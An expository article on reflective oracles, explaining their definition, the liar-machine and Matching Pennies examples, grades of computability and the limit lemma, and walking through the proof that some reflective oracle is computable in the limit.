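# How computable are reflective oracles, and how well can they be approximated?

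## What a reflective oracle is

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what randomized programs will output, including programs that consult the same device while they run. The word "oracle" comes from computability theory, which studies which problems programs can solve. There, an oracle is a black box that a program can query while it runs and that always answers, however hard the answer would be to compute. Theorists use oracles to find out what else a program could do if it had the solution to some hard problem.

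Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) as a foundation for game theory. They wanted to replace the players of classical game theory, which are listed by hand and treated as special objects, with ordinary programs inside a world that is itself a program. A player could then reason about its opponent the way it reasons about anything else in its surroundings. Later work has used reflective oracles mostly to define ideal predictors and ideal agents whose environment contains others like themselves.

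### Prediction in a circle

Reflective oracles address a problem that arises when programs try to predict each other, as in the game Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited time and memory, and each has the other's source code. (Kleene's recursion theorem lets two programs contain descriptions of each other.) If each player tries to predict the other by running its code, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on forever, so neither ever chooses.

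Suppose instead that both players have a cleverer method of prediction that never loops and is always right. If the first player is going to play heads, the second predicts this and plays tails. The first predicts that and plays tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it was going to play heads. Assuming that it was going to play tails leads to a similar contradiction, so the players cannot both have such a method.

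A halting oracle, the best-known kind of oracle, does not help. It correctly answers whether any given ordinary program ever stops. A player with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary program by asking whether it stops and running it if it does. But the opponent also has a halting oracle, and the oracle's answers don't cover programs that use one. A stronger oracle could cover those programs, but not programs that use the stronger oracle. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes the same problem in the theory of prediction. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method that predicts a sequence by weighing all the programs that might be producing it, with more weight on shorter programs. It needs more computing power than the sequences it is meant to predict, and giving both the predictor and those programs a stronger deterministic oracle does not close the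 gap.

In the talk slides *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) considered a weaker oracle, which reports a program's output if the program has one and may answer either 0 or 1 if the program loops. This oracle doesn't have to detect looping, but it still fails once programs can query it about themselves. A program can ask the oracle what the program itself will output, then return the opposite. Because that program halts, the oracle has to report its output correctly, but either answer is wrong. They avoided this problem by letting the oracle answer some questions at random.

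### Machines, queries and lost probability

A probabilistic Turing machine is a program that can flip fair coins. Here it can also query an oracle, whose answers may be random. For a machine T that takes a bit string x as input, λ(1|x) is the probability that T halts and outputs 1, and λ(0|x) is the probability that it halts and outputs 0. Both probabilities depend on the oracle.

The probabilities λ(1|x) and λ(0|x) need not add up to one, because a machine may run forever without producing an output. Suppose a machine G ignores its input and flips two coins. It outputs 1 on two heads, outputs 0 on two tails, and enters an infinite loop on a mixed result. Then λ(1|x) and λ(0|x) are both 1/4, and the remaining 1/2 is the probability that G never halts. Researchers call this lost probability mass.

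Such machines can also generate longer strings. T runs on the empty string to produce a first bit, then on that bit to produce a second, and so on, with fresh coin flips each time. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it. For G, every string of length n has probability 4^−n, so the 2^n strings of that length have a total probability of only 2^−n. This assignment of probabilities is a semimeasure, meaning that the probability of a string x is at least the sum of the probabilities of x0 and x1, whereas an ordinary probability distribution requires equality.

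An oracle query is a triple (T, x, p), where p is a rational number between 0 and 1. It represents the question of whether machine T, on input x, outputs 1 with probability above p. The oracle answers with a single bit, so an oracle O is fully described by the probabilities O(T, x, p) that it answers 1 to each query. An early version of the theory, in Benja Fallenstein's forum post *Multibit reflective oracles*, allowed questions about whole strings of output. Fallenstein's follow-up, *single bit reflective oracles are enough*, pointed out that this is unnecessary because the input x can contain the bits output so far. The probability of a string can then be found by querying the oracle about each next bit and multiplying the probabilities.

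Separate calls to the oracle are independent, even when they repeat the same query. If a repeated query always returned the same random bit, the randomness would be useless in a game such as Matching Pennies, because the second player could make the first player's query, learn the move, and win every time.

### The two conditions

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, call an oracle O reflective if it meets two conditions for every query (T, x, p):

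1. If λ(1|x) > p, then O(T, x, p) = 1.
2. If λ(0|x) > 1 − p, then O(T, x, p) = 0.

Where neither condition applies, the oracle may answer 1, answer 0, or randomize with any probability. The two conditions can't both hold, because λ(1|x) and λ(0|x) would then add up to more than one.

The conditions divide the values of the threshold p, from 0 to 1, into three regions. The oracle must answer 1 when p is below λ(1|x) and 0 when p is above 1 − λ(0|x). Its answer is unconstrained in the gap between those two points, endpoints included. The width of the gap is the probability that T produces no output. If T halts with probability one, the gap is the single point p = λ(1|x). For G, the gap runs from 1/4 to 3/4.

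The definition is deliberately circular. The machine T may query O, so λ(1|x) depends on the table O, which the conditions then constrain, like an equation with O on both sides. Nothing so far guarantees that a solution exists, and the obvious case to check is the program that defeated the deterministic oracle.

### The liar machine

Let L be the machine that queries the oracle on (L, ε, 1/2), where ε is the empty string, and outputs the opposite of the answer. The query is whether L outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, so L outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

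The oracle answers 1 to this query with some probability a. L outputs 0 exactly when the answer is 1, so λ(0|ε) = a and λ(1|ε) = 1 − a. There are three cases.

- If a is less than 1/2, then λ(1|ε) is greater than 1/2. The first condition demands a = 1, which contradicts the assumption.
- If a is greater than 1/2, then λ(0|ε) is greater than 1/2. The second condition demands a = 0, again a contradiction.
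- If a is exactly 1/2, then L outputs 0 and 1 with probability 1/2 each. Neither probability exceeds 1/2, so neither condition applies and the answer is legal.

So every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin flip. The bias of the coin depends on the threshold. If L uses the threshold 1/3 instead of 1/2, the same three cases leave only a = 2/3, so L outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/3. The oracle avoids the paradox because L's probability of outputting 1 equals the threshold, which is the only point where the oracle may answer at random.

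The same reasoning applies to Matching Pennies. Suppose the first player outputs 1, for heads, when the oracle reports that the second plays heads with probability above 1/2. The second player makes the corresponding query about the first, but plays tails when the oracle reports that heads is the likelier move. Write s and t for the first and second players' probabilities of playing heads. If t were above 1/2, the first player would always play heads, so the second would always play tails, making t zero. If t were below 1/2, the first would always play tails, so the second would always play heads, making t one. So t must be 1/2, and s must be too, because any other value of s would make t zero or one. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues proved a general result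 for players who use one oracle query to choose whichever of two actions has the higher payoff. Their strategies form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the players' queries.

### Filling in the lost probability

A program with access to a reflective oracle can estimate a machine's output probabilities by binary search on p, without running the machine. It first queries p = 1/2, then 3/4 if the answer is 1 or 1/4 if the answer is 0, and each further answer halves the remaining interval. If the machine halts with probability one, n queries locate λ(1|x) to within 2^−n. The oracle may answer randomly when p equals λ(1|x), but either answer keeps λ(1|x) in the interval because p is an endpoint of both halves.

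For a machine that may loop, the search still converges, but its limit can depend on how the oracle answers inside the gap. For G, which outputs nothing half the time, queries below 1/4 return 1 and queries above 3/4 return 0, so the limit lies between 1/4 and 3/4. If the oracle always answers 1 in the gap, the limit is 3/4. If it tosses a fair coin for each query in the gap, the limit varies from one search to the next and averages 1/2. Leike and colleagues take the average limit as the probability of outputting 1 and assign the remaining probability to 0. The result is the machine's completion, a full probability distribution in which each output has at least the probability that the machine gives it. With the coin-tossing oracle, G's completion assigns probability 1/2 to each output.

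Fallenstein and colleagues showed in a talk how to sample from the completion. Their program makes the current query of the binary search and flips a fair coin. On heads, it outputs the oracle's answer. On tails, it uses the answer to halve the interval and starts again. It stops after two flips on average, even if the original machine never stops. The successive answers are the binary digits of the point where the search would end. The program outputs the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on, so its chance of outputting 1 is the completed probability.

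Completion makes reflective oracles useful for prediction. A Solomonoff-style predictor draws a program at random, favouring short ones, and runs it, so it sometimes runs one that loops. With completion, the oracle supplies a distribution even for programs that loop, so the predictor does not need to exclude them.

In *Forum Digest*, a survey of the forum posts that led to the papers, jessicata (2015) recalls an earlier version in which the oracle had to answer 0 about any program that might fail to halt. That rule made it possible to test whether an ordinary program halts. The test wraps the program in another that outputs 1 when the first one stops, then queries the oracle about the wrapper with threshold 0. The answer is 1 if the program is certain to stop and 0 otherwise. *Multibit reflective oracles* dropped the rule and had the oracle behave as though every machine always produced output,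 with an arbitrary but fixed distribution in place of any missing output. After that change, the answers reveal looping less directly. If a completion gives G a probability of 0.6 for outputting 1, queries about G alone may not distinguish it from a machine that always halts and outputs 1 with probability 0.6.

### A gap or a single cutoff

Under the 2016 definition, an oracle can give inconsistent answers inside the gap. For example, it may answer 0 about G at p = 0.3 and 1 at p = 0.6, as though the probability of outputting 1 were both below 0.3 and above 0.6. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) rules this out with a stricter definition, which requires a single cutoff q for each machine and input, between λ(1|x) and 1 − λ(0|x). The oracle answers 1 for every p below q and 0 for every p above q. It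 may randomize only at p = q. The paper calls this a step reflective oracle because a graph of its answers against p is a single downward step.

For G, with a cutoff at 0.6, the two definitions compare as follows.

| Threshold p | Answer under the 2016 definition | Answer with a cutoff at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | anything | 1 |
| 0.5 | anything | 1 |
| 0.6 | anything | anything |
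| 0.7 | anything | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Every step reflective oracle meets the 2016 conditions. If λ(1|x) exceeds p, then q also exceeds p, and the answer is 1. If λ(0|x) exceeds 1 − p, then p exceeds q, and the answer is 0. Some oracles that meet the 2016 conditions, such as the erratic oracle, are not step reflective oracles. The two definitions agree for machines that halt with probability one, because q must then equal λ(1|x). The liar machine is one of these, so the oracle must answer its query with a fair coin flip under both definitions.

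A single cutoff q makes completion simpler. The binary search always ends at q, so no averaging is needed, and the completed probability is q for outputting 1 and 1 − q for outputting 0. Kusum adopts this step definition and takes the completion directly from the cutoff. This stricter definition also extends to machines with more than two possible outputs, which need one cutoff per symbol, with the cutoffs adding up to one. Wyeth and colleagues found the looser definition hard to extend this way, though they grant that it makes one of the central proofs slightly easier.

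They credit the single cutoff to the 2015 paper, which fits that paper's proof but less clearly fits its definitions. The main text of *Reflective Oracles* covers only machines that halt with probability one, for which the question does not arise. For machines that may loop, its closing section gives conditions that amount to the two from 2016. The single cutoff appears in the appendix, where the existence proof assigns one number to each machine and the oracle answers according to that number.

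### Many oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues used an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist. The theorem guarantees that some table of answers is consistent with itself but gives no method for finding one. There are a great many such tables, and the theorem does not single one out.

A variant of the liar machine shows this. Suppose H makes the query (H, ε, 1/2) and outputs the answer unchanged. If the oracle always answers 1, then H always outputs 1, so the answer is correct. Always answering 0 is also correct, and so is answering with a fair coin flip. H always halts, so this freedom does not come from lost probability. A game with several Nash equilibria leaves its players the same freedom, and Fallenstein and colleagues showed that each equilibrium of such a game corresponds to some reflective oracle.

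A machine that never halts on any input leaves even more freedom, because its gap runs from 0 to 1 and a step reflective oracle may place the cutoff anywhere in it. Wyeth and colleagues showed that any consistent answers about a set of machines that query the oracle only about one another can be extended to a full reflective oracle. So for a machine that always loops, we can set the cutoffs on successive inputs to 1/4 or 3/4 according to the bits of any infinite sequence, and each sequence gives a different reflective oracle.

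There are uncountably many infinite sequences and only countably many programs, so most reflective oracles are uncomputable. The existence proof does not settle whether at least one is computable, either exactly or in a weaker sense.

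## Computable, approximable from below, computable in the limit

An oracle's answer probabilities are real numbers, which may have infinitely many digits, so a program cannot always print them in full and stop. It may have to approximate them instead. Computability theory distinguishes several grades of approximation, which differ in the guarantees that come with the program's estimates.

Wyeth and colleagues define three notions of computability. In each definition, f is a real-valued function, and φ(x, k) is the k-th guess at f(x), a rational number that a program computes from x and k.

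- f is estimable if the k-th guess is always within 1/k of the true value: |f(x) − φ(x, k)| < 1/k for every x and k.
- f is lower semicomputable if the guesses never decrease as k grows and converge to f(x).
- f is limit-computable if the guesses converge to f(x), from any direction and at any speed.

Many authors call estimable functions "computable". Wyeth and colleagues avoid the word because it can also mean that a program outputs the exact value.

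Every estimable function is lower semicomputable. If φ(x, k) is within 1/k of f(x), then φ(x, k) − 1/k is at most f(x), and a program can output the largest of these lower bounds found so far. Every lower semicomputable function is limit-computable by definition. Neither converse holds.

The number √2 is estimable. (A single number counts as a function with no input.) Since √2 lies between 1 and 2, and the square of the midpoint, 1.5, is 2.25, which is more than 2, √2 is in the lower half of the interval. Each further halving takes one multiplication and one comparison, and after n halvings a program can output an estimate within 2^−n of √2.

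The halting probability is lower semicomputable but not estimable. In an ordinary programming language where no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, we can generate a random program by flipping a fair coin for each bit until the bits form a program. The probability of getting a program that halts is Chaitin's constant, Ω. A program p of |p| bits comes up with probability 2^−|p|, so Ω is the sum of 2^−|p| over all programs that halt. We can approximate Ω from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^−|p| whenever a program p halts. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes the same procedure for the probability that a random program prints a given string, which is the basis of Solomonoff induction.

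An algorithm that could estimate Ω to any desired accuracy would solve the halting problem. If r is within 2^−(n+1) of Ω, we can run all programs in parallel, adding each one's contribution to a total when it halts, until the total passes r − 2^−(n+1). The total is then less than 2^−n short of Ω. Any program of n bits or fewer that halted later would add at least 2^−n, which is more than the shortfall, so every such program still running will run forever.

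The output probabilities of an ordinary probabilistic machine, one without an oracle, are lower semicomputable too. A program can run the machine for k steps on each of the 2^k sequences of k coin flips and report the fraction on which it has output 1. If the machine halts with probability one, these probabilities are also estimable. Since λ(0|x) and λ(1|x) then add up to one, lower bounds on λ(0|x) give upper bounds on λ(1|x), and the program can increase k until the upper and lower bounds are close enough.

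We can write the halting problem as a function h, with h(e) = 1 if program e halts and h(e) = 0 if it doesn't. No program computes h, but a program can compute it in the limit by running e, guessing 0 until e halts, and guessing 1 from then on. These guesses never decrease, so h is also lower semicomputable. The opposite function, 1 − h, is limit-computable but not lower semicomputable. Its guesses start at 1 and drop to 0 if e halts, so they aren't always lower bounds. If 1 − h were lower semicomputable, a program could solve the halting problem by running e while computing lower bounds on 1 − h(e), because either e would halt or a bound would eventually rise above 0, proving that e never halts.

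### No deadline and no signal

Limit-computability guarantees that the program's guesses eventually get close to the right answer, but it doesn't provide a computable bound on how long this takes or a signal when it has happened. Leike compares the program to an anytime algorithm, which we can stop whenever we like to get a preliminary answer.

A guess can stay the same for a long time and still be wrong. For example, suppose a program goes through the whole numbers from 2 upwards and halts at the first n for which more than half of the numbers from 1 to n have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. The first such n is 906,150,257, although George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that none exists. The limit procedure's guess for this program therefore stays at "never halts" through more than 900 million failed tests before it changes to "halts".

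Suppose we had a computable bound b(e) on the stage at which the guesses about program e become final. We could run e for b(e) steps. If it had halted by then, the answer would be yes, and otherwise it would be no, because a later halt would change a guess that was supposed to be final. This would solve the halting problem, so no such b exists. A signal that the guesses have become final is impossible for the same reason, since we could run the procedure until the signal came and then read off the answer.

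The argument works for every limit-computable function f. If a program can compute, from x and k, a stage from which all guesses are within 1/k of f(x), then the guess at that stage is an estimate of the required precision, so f is estimable. Conversely, the estimates of an estimable function are themselves a sequence of guesses with a computable bound on this stage. A limit-computable function is therefore estimable exactly when at least one of its approximations has such a bound.

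The waiting times have no computable bound. Let B(n) be the longest running time of any halting program of n bits or fewer. If a computable function stayed above B(n) for all n, we could solve the halting problem by running each program for that many steps. The approximation to Ω is just as slow. By the argument about Ω above, its total cannot come within 2^−n of the limit until every halting program of n bits or fewer has halted.

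### Counting quantifiers

Some functions are not even limit-computable. The arithmetical hierarchy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* traces to work by Kleene and Mostowski in the 1940s, gives a way to identify them. It classifies yes-or-no questions by the logical form of their definitions. Each definition starts with quantifiers ("there exists" or "for all") and ends with a condition that a program can check. Consecutive quantifiers of the same kind count as one, because a single number can encode a pair or a longer list.

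| Level | Form of the definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | there exists y | The program halts: there exists a step at which it stops. |
| Π1 | for all y | The program never halts: for all s, it is still running after s steps. |
| Σ2 | there exists y such that for all z | The program halts on only finitely many inputs: there exists a number N such that for all inputs above N and all s, it is still running after s steps. |
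| Π2 | for all y there exists z | The program halts on every input: for all inputs there exists a step at which it stops. |
| Δ2 | both the Σ2 form and the Π2 form | The program halts on exactly one input. |

The example for Δ2 is the set of programs that halt on exactly one input, adapted from an example in *The arithmetic hierarchy* (Hadzilacos, 2025) of programs that accept exactly one string. Under the Σ2 definition, a program belongs to the set if there are an input x and a step t such that the program halts on x at step t and, for every other input and every s, is still running after s steps. Under the Π2 definition, a program belongs if it halts on some input and any two inputs on which it halts are the same.

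Every question in Σ1 or Π1 is also in Δ2, but Δ2 also contains questions that are in neither. Hadzilacos gives an example that combines the halting problem with its complement. The answer for a pair (e, b) is yes if b is 0 and program e halts, or if b is 1 and e runs forever. If this question were in Σ1, the question of whether a program runs forever would be too. A program could then search in parallel for evidence that e halts and evidence that e runs forever. One of the searches would succeed, which would solve the halting problem, and no program can do that. If the combined question were in Π1, the halting problem would be too, which leads to the same contradiction.

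Guessing in the limit cannot decide the Π2 example, whether a program halts on every input. Suppose that computable guesses φ(e, k), 1 for yes and 0 for no, converged to the right answer for every program e. Let D be the program that on input n computes φ(D, n), φ(D, n+1) and so on until it finds a 0, then halts. If the guesses about D settled on 0, D would find a 0 from any starting point and halt on every input, so the right answer would be 1. If they settled on 1, D would run forever on every sufficiently large input, so the right answer would be 0. The guesses about D therefore settle on the wrong answer or never settle.

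### The limit lemma

The limit lemma states that three properties are equivalent for a yes-or-no question about finite inputs: the question is limit-computable, a program with a halting oracle can decide it, and it is in Δ2. *Post’s Problem and the Priority Method in Synthetic Computability* (Zeng, 2024) credits the idea of limit computability to Joseph Shoenfield in 1959 and to Mark Gold, who overlooked Shoenfield's work and reintroduced the idea in 1964. Zeng also checked a proof of the lemma in the proof assistant Coq.

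The proof goes around the three properties in a circle.

Suppose the guesses φ(x, k) settle on the right answer as k grows. The answer is yes exactly when there is an n such that φ(x, k) = 1 for all k ≥ n, which is a Σ2 condition. The answer is no exactly when there is an n such that φ(x, k) = 0 for all k ≥ n, so the opposite question is also Σ2. The original question is therefore both Σ2 and Π2, which means it is Δ2.

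Next, take any question in Δ2. "Yes" and "no" each have a definition of the form "there exists y such that for all z". A program with a halting oracle can test any y by checking whether a second program, which searches for a z that breaks the condition, ever halts. If it never halts, the condition holds for all z. The first program tries y = 0, 1, 2 and so on, testing each y against both definitions. One of the two is true, so the search ends.

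Finally, let P be a program that decides the question with a halting oracle. To make the k-th guess without an oracle, we run P for k steps. Whenever P queries whether some program halts, we run that program for k steps and answer yes if it halts in that time and no otherwise. The guess is P's output, or 0 if P hasn't finished. With a true oracle, P finishes after finitely many steps and makes finitely many queries. Once k exceeds that running time and the running times of all the halting programs P queries, every simulated answer is correct, and so is every guess.

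The lemma does not limit how often the guesses change before they settle. The guess about halting changes at most once. The guess about halting on exactly one input changes at most twice, to yes when the first such input turns up and back to no if a second turns up. If the question is whether an odd number of the first n programs halt, the guess may change n times. Nies (2013), in *Calibrating the complexity of Delta 2 sets via their changes*, uses the number of changes to measure how hard Δ2 questions are. For some of these questions, no computable function bounds the number of changes.

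A version of the lemma holds for real-valued functions. Such a function f is limit-computable exactly when a program with a halting oracle can estimate it. To estimate f(x) to within 1/k, the program takes guesses that converge to f(x) and finds the first n such that no later guess differs from the n-th by more than 1/(2k). It tests each n by asking the oracle whether a search for a later guess that differs by more would halt. The n-th guess is then within 1/k of f(x).

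This version requires the inputs to be finite objects. Brattka (2018) showed in *A Galois connection between Turing jumps and limits* that when the inputs may be real numbers, the function must be continuous as well as limit-computable, and a program with a halting oracle must be able to compute how precisely it needs to know the input to reach a given precision in the output. Reflective oracles don't need these extra conditions, because every query (T, x, p) is a finite object.

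### Answer probabilities and their names

For an oracle that answers at random, the function to compute or approximate is O itself, which gives the probability of each answer to each query. Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm can make successive guesses at all these probabilities that converge to the right values.

If the function O were estimable, an ordinary probabilistic program could imitate the oracle perfectly. It would flip coins to generate the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1, while estimating O(T, x, p) ever more precisely, until it was clear which was smaller. It would answer 1 if the random number was smaller and 0 otherwise. It would stop with probability one, and the probability of answering 1 would be exactly O(T, x, p). If O is only limit-computable, a program can stop at stage k and flip a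 coin with the bias guessed so far, but it can't bound how far that bias is from the true one.

Unlike yes-or-no guesses, guesses at a probability may converge to it without ever being exactly right. For example, every reflective oracle answers the liar machine's query with probability 1/2, but a limit procedure may guess 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, all of which are too low.

For the same reason, a function can be limit-computable even when comparing its values with a rational number is not. Let f(e) be 1/(1 + m), where m is the number of inputs on which program e halts, and let f(e) be 0 if there are infinitely many. This function is limit-computable because we can count the halting inputs found so far and update the fraction. But f(e) is above 0 exactly when e halts on finitely many inputs, which is the Σ2 example in the table and not limit-computable. Leike's thesis uses a stricter definition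 that excludes this f, under which a function is limit-computable only if the question "is f(x) above q?" is in Δ2 for rational q. The definitions of Leike and of Wyeth and colleagues can disagree only when a value exactly equals a rational threshold. The choice matters because the liar machine shows that such ties are unavoidable for reflective oracles. We use the looser definition of Wyeth and colleagues here.

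Each call to the oracle gives a program a random bit, not the probability that the bit is 1. The program can estimate this probability by repeating the query and counting the 1s, but no finite number of calls makes the estimate certain. This is why Wyeth and colleagues hesitate to extend the result about output probabilities to machines with a random oracle. Without an oracle, a program can approximate λ(1|x) from below by running through the possible coin flips. With a random oracle, it must also weight each possible oracle answer by its probability, which the calls don't provide.

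A name of the oracle does supply it. A name is a table that lists, for each query and each k, a rational number within 2^−k of the answer probability. In the standard definition, given in *Admissibly Represented Spaces and Qcb-Spaces* (2020), a name of a real number is essentially a rapidly converging sequence of rationals. A name of a function contains one such sequence for each input. The function is estimable exactly when it has a computable name.

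A function has many names because each entry only has to be close enough to the true value. One name of the probability 1/2 lists 1/2 at every precision, and another lists 1/2 + 2^−k at precision k. We can also build a name by choosing between these two entries at each precision according to any infinite sequence of bits. If the sequence encodes the solution to the halting problem, the name is uncomputable, even though 1/2 is computable. A single name may therefore contain the solution to a problem only because of how we chose its entries, so to show that an oracle's probabilities contain enough information to solve the problem, we have to show that every name of the oracle does.

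Binary digits would leave much less choice, since most numbers have only one binary expansion. But *Randomness and Differentiability* (2011) explains that although every number with a computable name has computable binary digits, no single procedure converts the approximations in a name into digits. If every approximation so far is 1/2, the number could still be slightly less than 1/2, which makes its first digit 0, or slightly more, which makes it 1. This problem arises for reflective oracles because they must answer 1 to the liar machine's query with probability exactly 1/2.

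## How a reflective oracle can be computed in the limit

Wyeth and colleagues remark that the fixed-point proof by Fallenstein and colleagues left open whether a reflective oracle could be defined at any level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

Leike and colleagues then proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Leike credits Fallenstein with the sketch of the proof.

The program that makes the guesses works by trial and error, like a person solving a sudoku. It fills in rounded answers to a few queries, checks them for contradictions, fills in more, and goes back to change earlier answers when it gets stuck. There are infinitely many queries, so the program never finishes. The proof has to show that its answers converge anyway, and that their limits form a reflective oracle.

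### Finite tables of answers

A program can list all queries in a fixed order q1, q2, q3, .... A k-partial oracle is a table of answers to the first k queries. Each entry is the probability of answering 1 and must be a multiple of 2^−k, so there are finitely many possible tables for each k. For k = 1, the table has a single entry, which is 0, 1/2 or 1. For k = 2, it has two entries, each a multiple of 1/4, which gives 25 possible tables. For k = 5, there are 33^5, or about 39 million.

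A table at level k + 1 extends a table at level k if each of the first k entries is the same in both tables or differs by 2^−(k+1), which is one step on the finer grid. The entry for the new query can be any multiple of 2^−(k+1).

The maximum size of these moves halves at each level. After level k, an entry can move by at most 2^−(k+1) + 2^−(k+2) + … = 2^−k in total. So in an infinite chain of tables, each extending the one before, the entries for every query converge. Their limits form a complete oracle, and every entry at level k is within 2^−k of its limit.

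### Running a machine on a table

The program looks for contradictions by running the queried machines with the table in place of an oracle. The table covers only k queries, its entries are rounded, and the program can't wait forever for a machine to halt. The proof handles all three problems by ending any doubtful run without an output. Wyeth and colleagues use the following rules for running a machine T on a k-partial oracle. These differ from the 2016 rules only in the size of a safety margin, which is 2^−k here.

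- T runs for at most k steps. If it has not produced an output by then, it produces none.
- If T makes one of the first k queries and the entry is v, it receives the answer 1 with probability v − 2^−k and the answer 0 with probability 1 − v − 2^−k. A negative number counts as zero. With the remaining probability, the run ends without an output.
- If T makes any later query, the run ends without an output.

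At level 4, for example, a machine that makes a query whose entry is 3/4 receives a 1 with probability 11/16 and a 0 with probability 3/16, and the run ends there with probability 1/8.

We write λ_k(1|x) and λ_k(0|x) for the probabilities that T outputs 1 and 0 under these rules. A program can compute them exactly, because only finitely many combinations of coin flips and oracle answers are possible in k steps.

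If every entry is within 2^−k of the answer probability of some oracle O, then λ_k(1|x) is at most λ(1|x), the true probability with O, and λ_k(0|x) is at most λ(0|x). The margin makes each answer at most as likely as it would be with O, since v − 2^−k is at most O(q) and 1 − v − 2^−k is at most 1 − O(q). Stopping early only removes outputs, so it cannot raise either probability.

### The finite test

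A k-partial oracle is k-partially reflective if it meets the two conditions for a reflective oracle on the first k queries, with the simulated probabilities in place of the true ones. For each of those queries (T, x, p):

1. If λ_k(1|x) > p, then the entry is 1.
2. If λ_k(0|x) > 1 − p, then the entry is 0.

Passing this test means little at low levels. Most machines don't finish within a few steps, so most of the simulated probabilities are zero and the conditions are trivially satisfied.

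Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a table that fails cannot be the rounded version of any reflective oracle. Suppose we round the first k answer probabilities of a reflective oracle O to the nearest multiples of 2^−k, which changes each by at most 2^−(k+1). If λ_k(1|x) exceeds p, then the true probability λ(1|x) does too, because the simulation never overestimates. O therefore answers 1 with certainty, and rounding leaves a probability of 1 unchanged, so the table meets the first condition. The same reasoning with 0 in place of 1 gives the second condition, so the rounded version of O passes at every level.

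Leike and colleagues note that this step works only because the machines' output probabilities are lower semicomputable. Running a machine for longer can add outputs but never removes one, so the simulation approaches the true probability from below. If an approximation could overshoot, it might give 0.7 at some level for a machine that always halts and outputs 1 with probability 0.5. The test would then require the answer 1 at the threshold 0.6, where every reflective oracle must answer 0. It would reject correct tables, and the search might discard every chain that leads to a reflective oracle.

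The theory describes a machine by the probability of its next bit given the bits so far, and this choice matters here. In ordinary Solomonoff induction, the lower semicomputable quantity is the probability M(x) of a whole string x. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), whose numerator and denominator both rise as the approximation improves. If the first programs found all continue x with a 1, the ratio starts near one, then falls when programs that continue x with a 0 are found. A test based on such ratios could therefore reject correct tables.

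### The search

The program starts from a table at level 1 that passes the test. It tries the extensions of that table in a fixed order, moves to the first one that passes, and continues from there. When a table has no passing extension left to try, the program goes back one level and tries the next candidate. At any moment, it has a chain of tables, each extending the one before. Its guess for a query is the entry in the last table of the chain, or 0 if that table doesn't include the query.

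To show that the search never runs out of tables, the proof uses the theorem that a reflective oracle O exists. Rounding O at each level gives an infinite sequence of tables that pass the test. They form a chain because the entries for a query at levels k and k + 1 are within 2^−(k+1) and 2^−(k+2) of the same number, so they differ by at most one and a half steps of the finer grid. Both entries lie on that grid, so they differ by either zero steps or one. The program may never find this chain, but an infinite chain always leaves more tables to try.

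The program also changes its table at each level only finitely many times. It abandons a starting table only after trying every passing chain that begins there, and it never returns to that table. There are only three starting tables, and it can't abandon them all, so it eventually keeps one for good. That table has finitely many extensions, and the program can't abandon all of them without abandoning the starting table too, so it eventually keeps one of them for good. The same argument applies at level 3 and every later level.

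The guesses therefore converge. Once the tables up to level k have settled, the entries for the first k queries can change by at most 2^−k in the rest of the chain, even while the search is still replacing tables at higher levels. The program does not indicate when a table has settled, because that would require verifying that the tables above it never run out.

A program with a halting oracle can identify dead ends by checking whether a search through all the passing chains above a given table would ever end. If it would, the table is a dead end and the program skips it. The program can therefore move from level to level without backtracking, as we would expect from the limit lemma, since the reflective oracle is limit-computable.

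### Why the limit is reflective

Let O be the limit of the chain on which the search settles. Every table in the chain passes a finite test, but we have not yet shown that O meets the conditions for a reflective oracle, which cover machines that may run for any length of time and make any query.

The first step is to show that the simulated probability λ_k(1|x) never falls as k grows and approaches the true probability λ(1|x). At level k + 1 the machine has one more step and one more query. An old entry may drop by 2^−(k+1), but the safety margin shrinks by the same amount, from 2^−k to 2^−(k+1), so the probability of receiving a 1 doesn't fall. If the entry rises instead, the smaller margin keeps the probability of receiving a 0 from falling. The simulated probability also never exceeds λ(1|x), because every entry at level k is within 2^−k of its limit.

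It remains to show that the simulated probability gets arbitrarily close to λ(1|x). For some s, runs of at most s steps account for nearly all of the probability that T outputs 1 with O. Those runs can make only finitely many different queries. Once k is at least s and the table covers all of these queries, the only errors in these runs come from the rounding and the margin, and both shrink to zero.

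If a query (T, x, p) has λ(1|x) > p, then λ_k(1|x) > p at every sufficiently high level. The table at each of these levels passes the test, so its entry for the query is 1. The limit of the entries is therefore 1, and O answers 1, as the first condition requires. The same argument with λ(0|x) and 1 − p proves the second condition, which completes the proof.

### The liar machine, level by level

The liar machine L queries the oracle about whether L itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. To follow the search by hand, suppose this is the only query in the table and L takes five steps to make the query and produce its output.

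At levels 1 to 4, L doesn't finish in time. Both simulated probabilities are zero, and every value on the grid passes.

From level 5 on, L finishes. If the entry is v, then L outputs 1 when it receives a 0, which has probability 1 − v − 2^−k, and outputs 0 when it receives a 1, which has probability v − 2^−k. There are two ways to fail:

- If v is less than 1/2 − 2^−k, the simulated probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2. The test demands the entry 1, but v is less than 1/2.
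- If v is greater than 1/2 + 2^−k, the simulated probability of outputting 0 is above 1/2. The test demands the entry 0, but v is greater than 1/2.

Only 1/2 and its two neighbours on the grid survive. At level 5 these are 15/32, 16/32 and 17/32.

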